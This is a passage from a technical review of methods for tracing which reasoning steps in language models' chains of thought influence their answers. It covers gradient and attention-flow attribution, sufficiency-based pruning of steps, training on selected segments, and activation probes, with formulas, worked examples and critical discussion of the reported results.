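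Setting negative scores to zero discards cases where a sentence made the output less likely. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the sign. It works backwards through the model's operations and combines a token's effects across the response into one positive or negative contribution to the response's score. In deletion tests on Qwen3.5-9B, it had a lower RISE on 9 of 13 tasks than FlashTrace, which follows influence back through generated tokens for a limited number of rounds. A method can therefore trace negative influence through a long output and still give useful scores, if it doesn't rely on rows of positive shares.

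### Do longer paths matter?

The best test of the paths themselves is to remove them and leave everything else in place. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, did this for models that reason about images. Their direct scores measure how far the vector that an attention head adds from an earlier token points in the same direction as the layer's whole attention update. They sum over paths as above but multiply each link by a constant γ, so that they can give longer paths less weight, and they don't convert rows to shares:

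$$R = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

Removing the indirect paths worsened RISE for deleting image and text tokens from 0.187 to 0.273, a larger loss than from removing any other part of the method. In one example, an officer's cap was important evidence for the answer. The image patch showing the cap ranked 164th of 176 on direct scores, 51st when only the strongest path was counted, and 2nd when all the paths were added up. The influence had spread over many weak paths, so a method that keeps only the strongest link at each step would have missed most of it.

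*Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's response back through the earlier turns of a conversation. Scoring all the earlier turns directly found 18 per cent of the original sources in the TauBench dataset, on average across four models. Tracing each intermediate turn back in the same way raised this to 87 per cent. But tracing through intermediate turns also improved a retrieval method that compares texts without using the model's internals, from 39.8 to 76.5 per cent. Much of the benefit in these conversations therefore comes from including the intermediate turns, which may not require activations. Conversation turns are longer and more self-contained than steps in a reasoning trace, so the figures may not apply to reasoning steps.

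### Attention flow towards the answer

A later step can draw heavily on an earlier one without affecting the answer, as when a model explores an idea and abandons it. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) try to count only influence that reaches the answer. Their method, FlowTracer, builds a graph of tokens. The link from token i to a later token k has weight W, which is the attention from k to i averaged over all heads in the middle third of the layers.

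They first calculate how strongly each token connects to the answer. With h set to 1 at the end of the graph, they work backwards:

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{k,i}\, h(k)$$

This is the same sum over paths, restricted to those that end at the answer. If s5 counts as the answer to the pen problem, h is 0.70 for s4, 0.395 for s3, 0.234 for s2 and 1.00 for s1, the totals calculated earlier. They then reweight every link:

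$$W'_{k,i} = \frac{W_{k,i}\, h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Attention weights add up to 1 over the tokens that one position reads from, but not over the positions that read from one token. In the original matrix, the weights leaving s1 are 1.00, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10, which add up to 2.40. After reweighting, they are 0.234, 0.316, 0.35 and 0.10, which add up to 1. This property, called flow conservation, follows from the definitions, because the sum of W × h over all later tokens is h(i), and the formula divides by h(i).

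Finally, the method divides one unit of flow equally among the question's tokens and sends it forward along the new weights. A token's score depends on how much flow passes through it. A link to an abandoned idea carries little flow because h is small there.

Conservation is an accounting choice that makes the scores easy to compare, not a property found in the model. When one token reads from another, the information stays available to every other token, so nothing in a transformer corresponds to a fixed amount of flow that divides at each branch. Because every question token starts with the same amount of flow and all of it must reach the answer, a word in an irrelevant sentence contributes as much as a number that the calculation needs.

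Averaging over layers also discards their order. Suppose s4 reads from s1 in layer 20 and s5 reads from s4 in layer 15. The graph contains a path from s1 to s5, but what s4 received in layer 20 is not available in layer 15, so it can reach s5 only through the words the model then writes.

To test the scores, Dong and colleagues took 500 responses by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to school mathematics problems and cut each one off at a random point. They then blocked attention to 20 per cent of the tokens before the cut and let the model continue.

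| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

This is causal evidence that tokens with high flow matter more to the rest of the response. The test includes the sampling route because the model writes new text. In about two thirds of the cases where the high-flow answer changed, its correctness stayed the same, so the old and new answers must either both have been wrong or have been the same value in a different form.

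The test doesn't show why those tokens matter. Many are punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names. A full stop at the end of a step can attend to the whole step, so later tokens may get a summary of the step from it. Blocking it could also disrupt the model simply because heads often attend to punctuation. The reported experiment compares only the three groups in the table. A fourth group, made up of the tokens with the highest raw attention, would have shown what the reweighting adds.

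The researchers did compare FlowTracer with raw attention for reinforcement learning. They started from GRPO, a training method in which a model writes several responses to a problem and learns to make the better ones more likely. GRPO normally gives every token of a response the same weight. FlowTracer multiplies the weight by 1.5 for the 40 per cent of tokens with the most flow. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with responses of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

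| Tokens with extra weight | 4B, 1,000 tokens | 4B, 8,000 tokens | 8B, 1,000 tokens | 8B, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 50.3% |
| Random | 37.2% | 44.7% | 39.6% | 50.9% |
| High attention | 38.6% | 47.2% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| High flow | 39.4% | 48.6% | 43.4% | 52.5% |

Flow beats raw attention by 0.8 to 2.1 points, but the gain depends on the settings. For the smaller model with short responses, doubling the weight instead of multiplying it by 1.5 cut accuracy to 33.3 per cent, and weighting tokens by their flow values cut it to 28.7 per cent. Dong and colleagues conclude that flow works better as a ranking than as a measure of size. Their conclusion also counts against reading the values as literal shares of influence.

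Selecting high-flow tokens only from punctuation and other delimiters brought the same model to 38.8 per cent, most of the way to the full method's 39.4. Selecting only from content words gave 37.6. Most of the improvement therefore comes from tokens that don't indicate which fact or calculation the answer used. Scores for whole steps might avoid this difficulty, since a step includes its punctuation, but the study didn't test them.

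The comparison by Yuan and colleagues is less favourable to FlowTracer. On six sets of visual reasoning problems, FlowTracer's RISE for deleting image and text tokens averaged 0.25, about the same as for a method that traces only direct contributions. Their test ranks input tokens by their effect on the whole response, whereas FlowTracer ranks tokens by the flow they carry to the answer. The result therefore doesn't contradict the blocking experiment, but it suggests that summing over paths helps only when the links measure direct influence well.

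### Graphs of the computation behind one step

The paths described so far connect steps or tokens but don't show what the model computes between them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) draw a separate graph for each step, with parts of the model's internal computation as nodes. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes out its working but was not specially trained for long reasoning.

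Each layer has attention heads and a small network. The network's activations are hard to interpret because many numbers are active at once and each can take part in several functions. The researchers trained a transcoder to imitate each network. A transcoder produces nearly the same output from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people can often recognise what a feature responds to. The researchers then replaced the original networks with the transcoders, so their graphs describe an approximation of the model.

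For each step, the graph connects the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. Each link is an estimate of how much one node contributes to another. The researchers kept the nodes and links that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. A common way to measure this influence is to apply the path formula again, with absolute values so that positive and negative links don't cancel.

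They summarised each graph with statistics instead of reading thousands of graphs individually. These statistics included the number of active features, the strength of their activations and the density of links. They then trained a classifier on the statistics to predict whether the step was correct. They measured success by the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent.

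| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The other methods included probes trained on the step's average hidden state and measures of the model's confidence. The graphs contain information about errors that these methods missed. But the classifier would be hard to use as an error detector, because to catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, it would have to flag 37 per cent of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80 per cent in GSM8K. The GSM8K labels came from a larger language model. In a check on the synthetic tasks, its labels matched those of human annotators on 84 per cent of steps, but agreement beyond chance was only fair (a kappa of 0.26), partly because wrong steps are rare.

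The patterns are mostly specific to one kind of task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 per cent on GSM8K, and one trained on true/false expressions scored 44.4 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together recovered most of the lost performance.

The pattern of connections was the least useful part of the graph for predicting errors on the arithmetic task. Removing the statistics about connections and paths lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9 per cent, while removing those about the nodes' activation and influence lowered it to 88.3.

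Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct an error. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding them. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph for that step showed a highly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two interventions show that individual features in the graphs can cause particular errors, but not how often the same approach would work.

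The researchers use the overall statistics of a graph of this kind and don't add up influence by earlier step, so the graph isn't an influence matrix. It could help to explain an entry in one, though. If a matrix links s4 to s5, for example, the graph for s5 might show whether the features involved represent the number 31 or only the repeated wording. Every layer needs its own trained transcoder, and Zhao and colleagues say that their method takes too much compute to serve as a practical checker.

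## From influence scores to a retained set of steps

A 62-step text has 1,891 influence scores. To find the steps needed to reach the answer, these scores have to be reduced to a short list of steps, but the scores alone don't show which steps to keep. Nikankin and colleagues remove steps for as long as the model can still reach the right answer from the remaining text. The steps that are left form the core subsequence.

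Removing a single step seldom changes the answer, so the researchers test whole sets of steps. They don't replace steps with paraphrases or errors because, with many replacements at once, it would be hard to tell whether a change in the answer came from the lost steps or from the new text.

### Sufficiency and attainability

Sufficiency is the share of sampled answers that are correct when the model sees the problem and only the retained steps. The researchers add a phrase that makes the model answer immediately, such as "So the answer is" and the start of an answer box, and sample K = 5 completions:

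$$\text{Sufficiency}(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{completion } k \text{ of } (x \circ T \circ \sigma) = a^*\big]$$

Here x is the problem, T is the retained steps in their original order, σ is the added phrase, a* is the correct answer, and ∘ joins pieces of text. A set passes at 0.8 or above, meaning at least four correct answers out of five. The researchers sample answers rather than measure the probability of the correct one, which would be finer, because one answer can take several forms, such as 5 + x and x + 5. They use matching rules to recognise equivalent answers.

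The added phrase leaves no room for further steps, so the model has to do any missing calculation while it writes the answer. Sufficiency therefore depends partly on how much the model can work out without writing it down. The forced-answer measure that Bogdan and colleagues compared with resampling also leaves no room for further steps, and it ranks calculations above plans. Core subsequences might therefore consist mostly of calculations too, but Nikankin and colleagues got inconclusive results when they tried to sort the steps in them by function.

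A retained set containing only "The answer is 62" would be sufficient without explaining anything. Attainability is meant to exclude such sets by measuring how naturally the retained steps follow from the problem. It uses perplexity, the exponential of minus the average log probability of the tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Let R be the perplexity of the retained steps, F that of the full trace, and D that of the added phrase followed directly by the correct answer, each given the problem. Then

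$$\text{Attainability} = \frac{D - R}{D - F}$$

The attainability score is 1 when the retained steps have the same perplexity as the full trace, and 0 when they have the same perplexity as the correct answer stated immediately after the problem. If the full trace has a perplexity of 1.5, the immediate answer 21.5 and the retained steps 3.5, attainability is (21.5 − 3.5) / (21.5 − 1.5) = 0.9. The threshold is again 0.8, which here allows a perplexity of up to 5.5.

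Because perplexity is an average, a single missing step in the argument has little effect on it. Suppose the 200 tokens of a retained set have a perplexity of 1.5, and removing a step lowers the probability of one token to 1 in 22,000. The perplexity rises only to 1.58. The set would need about 26 such tokens to fail the test, so it can easily include a result whose derivation has been removed.

### Which traces qualify

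The researchers generate one trace per problem with greedy decoding and stop at 8,000 tokens. They keep a trace only if the model finishes it, the answer is correct, and the model gets at least four of five sampled answers wrong when it answers without reasoning.

They then delete shortcut steps. A step counts as a shortcut if it passes the sufficiency test alone, puts the correct answer in a box, or announces an answer in a phrase such as "So the answer is 21". If the remaining steps are no longer sufficient, they exclude the trace. On HARP, the number of problems falls as follows for the models that lose the smallest and the largest share:

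| Problems left | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,280 | 4,886 |
| Trace finished | 4,726 | 2,752 |
| Reasoning needed | 4,360 | 2,465 |
| Answer correct | 3,578 | 2,169 |
| Sufficient without shortcuts | 2,430 | 726 |

The last filter excludes about two thirds of the correct traces from each of the three DeepSeek models. One likely reason is that a step can be a shortcut because it sets up the last calculation. In the pen problem, "now multiply 31 by 2" would be enough for most models to answer 62, so the researchers would delete it along with any sentence that announced the answer. The results therefore describe traces that still lead to the answer after the loss of every step that gives it away. (The pen problem itself would not qualify, since a model that can solve it without writing anything has no need of a trace.)

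Finally, they cut each trace to its sufficient prefix, the shortest opening stretch that passes both tests. This discards any checking after the model could already answer and makes the text less likely to contain two complete solutions. On average, the prefix covers 34 to 64 per cent of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. The procedure never removes the last step of the prefix, because the stretch without it did not pass both tests.

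### Walking back from the last step

The first stage of the selection starts with the last step of the prefix and uses the gradient scores to rank that step's predecessors by their influence on it. It adds predecessors to the retained set, highest-ranked first, until they account for a fraction t of the total influence on that step. It then does the same for each step it has added, working backwards through the text.

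The paper's text loosely describes this rule as adding all predecessors whose cumulative influence exceeds a threshold. In the printed code, the threshold t applies to a running total of shares, and the predecessor that brings the total to t or above is included. In the influence matrix for the pen problem, the shares of influence on s5 are 0.70 from s4, 0.15 from s3, 0.10 from s1 and 0.05 from s2. The shares of influence on s4 are 0.50 from s1, 0.35 from s3 and 0.15 from s2.

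| t | Added for s5 | Added for s4 | Retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | s4 | s1 | s1, s4, s5 |
| 0.6 | s4 | s1, s3 | s1, s3, s4, s5 |
| 0.9 | s4, s3, s1 | s1, s3, s2 | all five |

Without the backward recursion, t = 0.6 would keep only s4 and s5, because s4 alone supplies 70 per cent of the influence on s5. The recursion adds s1 and s3, which supply the numbers for s4.

The researchers begin with t = 0.1, run both tests on the resulting set, and raise t by 0.1 until a set passes. In the pen problem, every value of t from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the same three steps, s1, s4 and s5. If they pass, the search ends at t = 0.1.

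The rule favors the start of the trace because every retained step brings in at least its strongest predecessor, which brings in its own, until the walk reaches the first step. The first step is therefore always retained at this stage, even if its text is only "Okay, let me think". This happens because the matrix has no column for the question, which is also why the first step always has a total of 1.00 under path composition. For the same reason, a step that merely restates the question, like s3, must still bring in a predecessor.

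### Other ways to set a cut-off

An absolute cut-off ignores every score below a fixed value. With a cut-off of 0.3 on the shares, walking back from s5 retains s1, s3, s4 and s5. But when the model was nearly certain to write a step, all the raw gradient scores in that step's row are small, so a cut-off that suits most rows could leave a calculation like s4 with no predecessors.

A cut-off set at a fraction of the largest score adjusts to the scale of the matrix, but a single entry then sets the cut-off for all the others. In the pen matrix, the largest share is the uninformative 1.00 from s1 to s2. A cut-off at a tenth of that, 0.10, removes only the link from s2 to s5, and the walk back still retains every step.

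Keeping a fixed number of links per step avoids this problem, but it treats a step with one dominant source like a step with many weak ones. In the pen problem, keeping one predecessor per step retains s1, s4 and s5, while keeping two retains all five steps. The cumulative rule adapts the number to each step, taking one predecessor for s5 and two for s4 at t = 0.6. However, it can keep many steps in long traces. If influence on the hundredth step is spread almost evenly over its 99 predecessors, even t = 0.1 brings in about ten of them.

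The retained set also depends on whether links are compared by the step they leave or the step they enter. Li and colleagues, who compared written and latent steps, draw their graphs by dropping links below a tenth of the largest value in the matrix and keeping only the strongest outgoing link from each step. For the pen problem, this leaves a chain from s1 through s2, s3 and s4 to s5. The link from s1 to s4 is dropped because s1 affects s2 and s3 more, even though s1 is the largest influence on s4. Such a rule can make reasoning look more sequential than the full matrix does, although Li and colleagues use it only for display.

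### Removing steps one at a time

The second stage ranks the surviving steps by their average influence on later steps and tries to remove them one at a time, starting with the least influential. After each attempt, the researchers run both tests on the smaller set. If it passes, the removal stands. If not, they restore the step and move it to the back of the queue. The process ends when they have tried and failed to remove every step still in the queue since the last successful removal.

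In the pen problem, suppose that the first stage has left s1, s4 and s5. Using the shares as scores, the average influence is 0.60 for s1 and 0.70 for s4, so the procedure tries removing s1 first. The model can answer without "3 boxes of 12 make 36" once it has "36 - 5 = 31", so the procedure removes s1. Removing s4 as well would leave only "now multiply 31 by 2", which is sufficient but an odd way to begin a solution, so whether the procedure accepts this removal depends on attainability. The core subsequence is therefore either s4 and s5 or s5 alone. It omits the step that produced the 36 because the written result of a calculation can replace the steps behind it. A core subsequence contains only what the model needs to answer, which can be much less than the full calculation.

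The average that determines the order covers every later step in the prefix, including steps the first stage discarded. In this example, s1 has a high average mainly because of its influence on s2 and s3. If only s4 and s5 counted, the average would be 0.30.

Nikankin and colleagues define the core subsequence as the shortest set of steps that passes both tests. Finding it would mean testing every subset, and a 62-step prefix has more than four quintillion subsets. Their procedure guarantees only that, when it stopped, no single further removal had passed both tests, so the result can be much longer than the shortest set. If a trace derives a result once in two steps and again in five, and the first removal breaks the two-step version, the procedure may keep the five-step one.

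The researchers also use the stages to label steps. They call steps dropped in the first stage removable and steps in the final set non-removable, and they later train classifiers to predict these labels. They leave the steps removed in the second stage unlabelled, though these make up a large part of the text, because they regard importance as a matter of degree. On average, the first stage removes 24 to 39 per cent of the prefix and the second stage another 40 to 53 per cent, so trial and error removes more steps than the influence threshold in every model and dataset.

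### How much remains

Nikankin and colleagues compare their method with two others. In the random version, they skip the first stage and try removing every step of the prefix in random order, using the same tests. In the text-based version, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the problem and the prefix, picks out the steps that contribute nothing, and ranks the rest by importance for the second stage. The table gives the average size of the final set as a percentage of the prefix.

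| Dataset and model | Gradient scores | Random order | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| HARP, DeepSeek 1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 |
| HARP, DeepSeek 7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 |
| HARP, DeepSeek 14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 |
| HARP, OLMo-3-7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek 1.5B | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
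| MATH-500, DeepSeek 7B | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek 14B | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| MATH-500, OLMo-3-7B | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

With gradient scores, 18.0 to 30.8 per cent of the prefix remains, or very roughly 7 to 19 per cent of the whole trace. So the models can reach the right answer from a small part of what they wrote, at least on problems that pass the filters.

The gradient scores give smaller sets than random order in nine of the ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 4.0 points. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, the difference is about two steps in a prefix of 62. The differences on HARP are probably too large to be sampling error, since it has between 726 and 2,430 problems per model. MATH-500 has only 114 to 235 problems per model, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's gain of 1.7 points on it is close to the standard error of the average set size, which is about 1.5 points.

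The exception is OLMo on HARP, where random order does better by 2.2 points. This conflicts with the paper's statement, repeated on Nikankin and colleagues' project page, that the gradient version consistently gives the smallest sets. The table may contain a mistake, because elsewhere the paper gives the average for the same model and dataset as 20.1 per cent instead of 26.3. With the lower figure, the gradient scores would do better in all ten comparisons. But the two sets of figures also differ by 0.7 to 3.6 points for the other models on HARP. Those gaps are comparable to the advantage over random order, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

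For every model and dataset, the gradient version gave the smallest set on more problems than any other method. Since that includes OLMo on HARP, either it lost by wider margins than it won there, or the lower average is correct.

### How much the scores contribute

In the nine comparisons where the gradient scores do better, the random version still achieves at least 94 per cent of their reduction, so most of the result comes from testing the model after every removal. The rest comes from the threshold, the ranking or both, since the random version uses neither. Testing a version that keeps the threshold but shuffles the ranking would show how much each contributes.

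The gradient scores have a clearer advantage in running time. The first stage can discard a quarter to a third of the prefix in at most ten rounds of testing, whereas the random version has to try every step at least once. Nikankin and colleagues say the random version takes significantly longer to run.

Gemini does worse than random order in all ten comparisons, by 5.4 to 12.3 points. The researchers take the gap between Gemini and the gradient scores as evidence that activations contain more information than text about which steps matter. But a random order contains no such information, so a lack of information doesn't explain why Gemini does worse than random. The prompts tell Gemini to keep steps that contribute directly or indirectly to the answer. For the pen problem, a sensible reader would keep s1, s3, s4 and s5, although the tests may accept s4 and s5 alone. Gemini may be identifying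 the logical support for the answer reasonably well while the tests measure something else. It also has to choose the initial set without running the model. If that set already fails a test, few further removals can pass, so the set stays large.

Removal can also work without a separate influence score. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly deletes the reasoning tokens whose removal least reduces the likelihood under the model. Computing likelihood requires no sampling, so the outcome doesn't depend on five random answers. Smaller models trained on the shortened traces did better than models trained on equally long traces from a compression method supervised by a frontier model. Attention scores could predict the order of deletion, which suggests that internal measures that take little compute can predict some of what repeated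 deletion finds, although this was shown for single tokens rather than steps.

### Chance in five samples

Five answers give a rough estimate of how often a model is right. Suppose that a set of steps leads to the correct answer 60 per cent of the time, well below the required 80. The probability of at least four correct answers out of five is

$$5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.34$$

so the set passes about one time in three. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, and the chance of passing at least once if the procedure tries three sets with the same true accuracy.

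| True accuracy | Passes one test | Passes at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 24% |
| 60% | 34% | 71% |
| 80% | 74% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | over 99% |

The errors don't cancel out, because the procedure keeps any removal that passes. If there are ten possible removals and each would lower the true accuracy to 60 per cent, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The procedure never restores a step whose removal passed by luck, but it usually retests one whose removal failed by bad luck. Some core subsequences therefore probably support the correct answer less than 80 per cent of the time, and core subsequences are probably smaller on average than they would be with a more precise test.

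The printed code runs a new evaluation at every attempt. A second attempt never involves exactly the same set, because at least one other step has been removed since the first. But if that step was irrelevant, the true accuracy is unchanged and the attempt is in effect a repeat. Repeats would help less if the software restarted from the same random seed each time, because the sampled answers would tend to agree. The first stage has a similar weakness because it stops at the first threshold that passes. After a lucky result at a low t, it discards many steps together and labels them all removable.

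Chance may also favor random order in this comparison, because the random version makes more attempts and so has more opportunities for lucky removals. If so, the gradient scores are more useful than they appear in the table. Sampling several dozen new answers from each final set would show whether the two methods' sets are equally sufficient.

Unnecessary steps stay in the final set when attempts to remove them fail by chance. Nikankin and colleagues print random examples of non-removable steps, including "Let's compute vectors" and a request for the square root of 3481. Neither contains a result. They may have been kept by chance, or because they made the next step more probable and so raised attainability.

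### Changing the thresholds

Nikankin and colleagues repeated the gradient version on MATH-500 with attainability thresholds of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. The first three gave similar prefixes and final sets in every model. At 0.99, both grew, because the procedure could remove fewer steps before the text became too improbable. The researchers chose 0.8 because it was in the middle of the range where changing the threshold made little difference. They ruled out values below 0.6, which they say lead to degenerate outputs.

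This stability means that the reported sizes don't depend on the exact choice of 0.8. It also suggests that sufficiency, rather than attainability, usually determines which steps stay when the threshold is between 0.6 and 0.9. If many removals had failed because the text became too improbable, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 should have preserved more steps.

For a set of steps to count as sufficient, they considered requiring only four or five correct answers out of five, and chose four to allow for an occasional sampling error. Requiring all five would mean fewer sets passed by luck, since a set with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would pass only 8 per cent of the time. But a set with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would fail 41 per cent of the time, so more unnecessary steps would remain, and reducing both errors would require a larger sample.

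### Selecting segments for training

Wang and colleagues also use a cumulative threshold, but they use it to decide which parts of a trace a model should learn from. Their scores measure influence on the correct final answer rather than on every later step, so they need only one ranking and no walk backwards. They divide the strength of each segment by the total for the trace, take segments from the top until the shares reach τ = 0.7, and then drop any whose consistency is above β = 0.8:

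$$k^* = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{Strength}'(S_{\pi(i)}) \ge \tau\Big\}, \qquad \text{keep } S_{\pi(i)} \text{ if } i \le k^* \text{ and } \text{Consistency}(S_{\pi(i)}) \le \beta$$

Here Strength′ is a segment's share of the total strength, and π lists the segments from strongest to weakest. For example, if the shares are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, the first three add up to 0.75. If the second segment has a consistency of 0.9, the rule keeps only the first and third.

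No test checks whether the selected segments alone lead to the answer. Wang and colleagues set τ by adding segments one by one and comparing how much the selected and rejected ones raised the share of correct answers. The rejected segments looked less useful in other ways too. They repeated earlier text more often, and Qwen3-8B classified 49 per cent of them as unfinished thoughts, compared with 26 per cent of the selected ones.

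During training, the model still sees the whole trace, but only tokens in the selected segments count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \log P(o_t \mid \text{problem and all tokens before } t)$$

where m is 1 for a token in a selected segment and 0 otherwise. The text therefore remains coherent, and the model simply isn't trained to reproduce the rejected parts. The researchers trained three models on traces for 817 mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks.

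| Model and decoding | Before training | Full traces | Selected segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, greedy | 36.7% | 44.8% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B, greedy | 57.7% | 62.1% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, greedy | 41.4% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, sampled | 49.5% | 50.9% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, sampled | 64.5% | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sampled | 41.5% | 43.4% | 45.0% |

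Selection did better in every row, and the models' answers were 3 to 18 per cent shorter than after training on full traces. The gains with greedy decoding are less reliable because the model attempts each problem only once. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 26.7 to 40.0 per cent on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and fell from 70 to 60 per cent on another small benchmark. With several sampled answers per problem, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.6 points.

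The researchers also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on segments chosen by other rules:

| Segments that count towards the loss | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| High strength and moderate consistency | 46.9% | 51.7% |
| High strength only | 46.9% | 51.4% |
| Everything up to the first correct answer | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| Segments that raise confidence in the correct answer | 44.7% | 50.3% |
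| Segments whose removal raises perplexity | 44.7% | 50.2% |
| Segments with high entropy | 44.5% | 51.2% |

The consistency limit adds at most 0.3 points. Keeping everything up to the first correct answer, which resembles a sufficient prefix, needs no influence scores and comes within 0.7 points of the full method. The confidence rule is the closest to a sufficiency test, because it keeps a segment only if that segment makes the model more confident of the correct answer. It selects 24 per cent of the segments, and training on them does no better than training on full traces. Wang and colleagues say the rule misses segments that help indirectly, such as early work on understanding the question or ruling out a wrong approach. A small set of segments that lets a model answer is therefore not necessarily the best material for teaching another model to reason.

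Deleting the rejected segments from the training text, instead of keeping them as context, gave an accuracy of 43.9 per cent with greedy decoding and 49.2 per cent with sampling. The sampled figure is below the 50.9 per cent for full traces. It is unclear whether deletion lowered greedy accuracy, because the paper reports 44.8 per cent for full traces in one table and 43.5 in another. The other deletion rules that Wang and colleagues tried also lowered accuracy with sampling, in one case to 44.5 per cent.

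## Predicting from activations which steps are retained

The selection procedure can evaluate a step only after the model has written the rest of the trace, and each evaluation requires sampled answers. Nikankin and colleagues found that a small classifier can use the hidden states at a step to predict whether the procedure will retain it, with an accuracy of about 80 per cent or more. They conclude that reasoning models internally "know" which steps are important (the quotation marks are from their project page).

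### Labels and probe

The probe learns to distinguish removable steps, which the first stage dropped, from important steps, which make up the core subsequence. Steps dropped after the first stage have no label. If the core subsequence of the pen problem is s4 and s5, then s2 and s3 are removable and s1 has no label.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property, here a step's label, from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. Nikankin and colleagues replay the problem and the sufficient prefix, average each layer's hidden states over the tokens of a step, and join the averages from all L layers into one long vector x. A two-layer network turns x into a probability:

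$$x = \big[\bar h^1;\dots;\bar h^L\big], \qquad \bar h^l = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s} h_t^l, \qquad P(\text{important}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{ReLU}(Vx + b) + c\big)$$

The matrix V reduces x to 128 numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and σ converts the final score to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers train and test on equal numbers of removable and important steps, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

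The replay covers the whole prefix, but the attention mask prevents text after the step from affecting the probe's input. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) relies on the mask in the same way to predict a model's decision to use a tool. Replay normally reproduces the hidden states from generation, but Nikankin and colleagues delete shortcut steps first, so the states after a deleted step can differ from those in the original run.

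### Accuracy

The table gives the probe's accuracy when the model reads the step in context and when it reads the step alone.

| Model | HARP, in context | HARP, alone | MATH-500, in context | MATH-500, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 68.9% | 83.8% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 80.6% | 56.7% | 80.5% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 82.5% | 57.3% | 83.5% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 82.5% | 72.7% | 80.5% | 61.5% |
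| OLMo-3-7B | 81.6% | 70.5% | 82.8% | 72.3% |

According to the paper's text, performance drops by 10 to 20 per cent without context, but in these results the drop ranges from 8 to 25 points. For the two smaller DeepSeek models, the step alone is little help in predicting its label.

The accuracies are slightly inflated, because the researchers used results on the evaluation steps both to choose the probe's design and to pick the best of each probe's 30 training rounds to report. A purely linear probe on all layers is nearly as accurate, at 75.0 to 80.4 per cent on HARP and 79.5 to 85.6 per cent on MATH-500.

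Leaving out the middle cases makes the task easier. Nikankin and colleagues say that the two extremes give the cleanest labels. But the labelled steps make up only about 47 to 60 per cent of a prefix, and using the probe to shorten a trace would require a decision about every step. In an average GPT-OSS-20B prefix on HARP, about 14 of the 62 steps are important, 23 are removable and 25 have no label. At 80 per cent accuracy on both kinds, the probe would discard about three of the 14 important steps, and the reported accuracy does not measure how it would treat the 25 unlabelled ones. If importance is a matter of degree, the probe's scores for those 25 should mostly fall between those for the other two groups.

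### Is the information missing from the text?

Nikankin and colleagues also tried to predict the labels from text. Classifiers they trained on word sequences and on sentence embeddings did moderately well. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge steps, but its accuracy was at most 60 per cent, even when it could read the surrounding trace. They conclude that the text alone is probably not enough.

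This comparison is uneven because the trained text classifiers saw only the step, while Gemini saw the context but had no labelled examples to learn from. As in the selection experiment, Gemini was also asked about logical support, which the tests used to produce the labels don't measure. For example, one step labelled removable calculates that the numbers from 0 to 26 add up to 351. If a later step uses 351, its instructions give Gemini a reason to keep that calculation.

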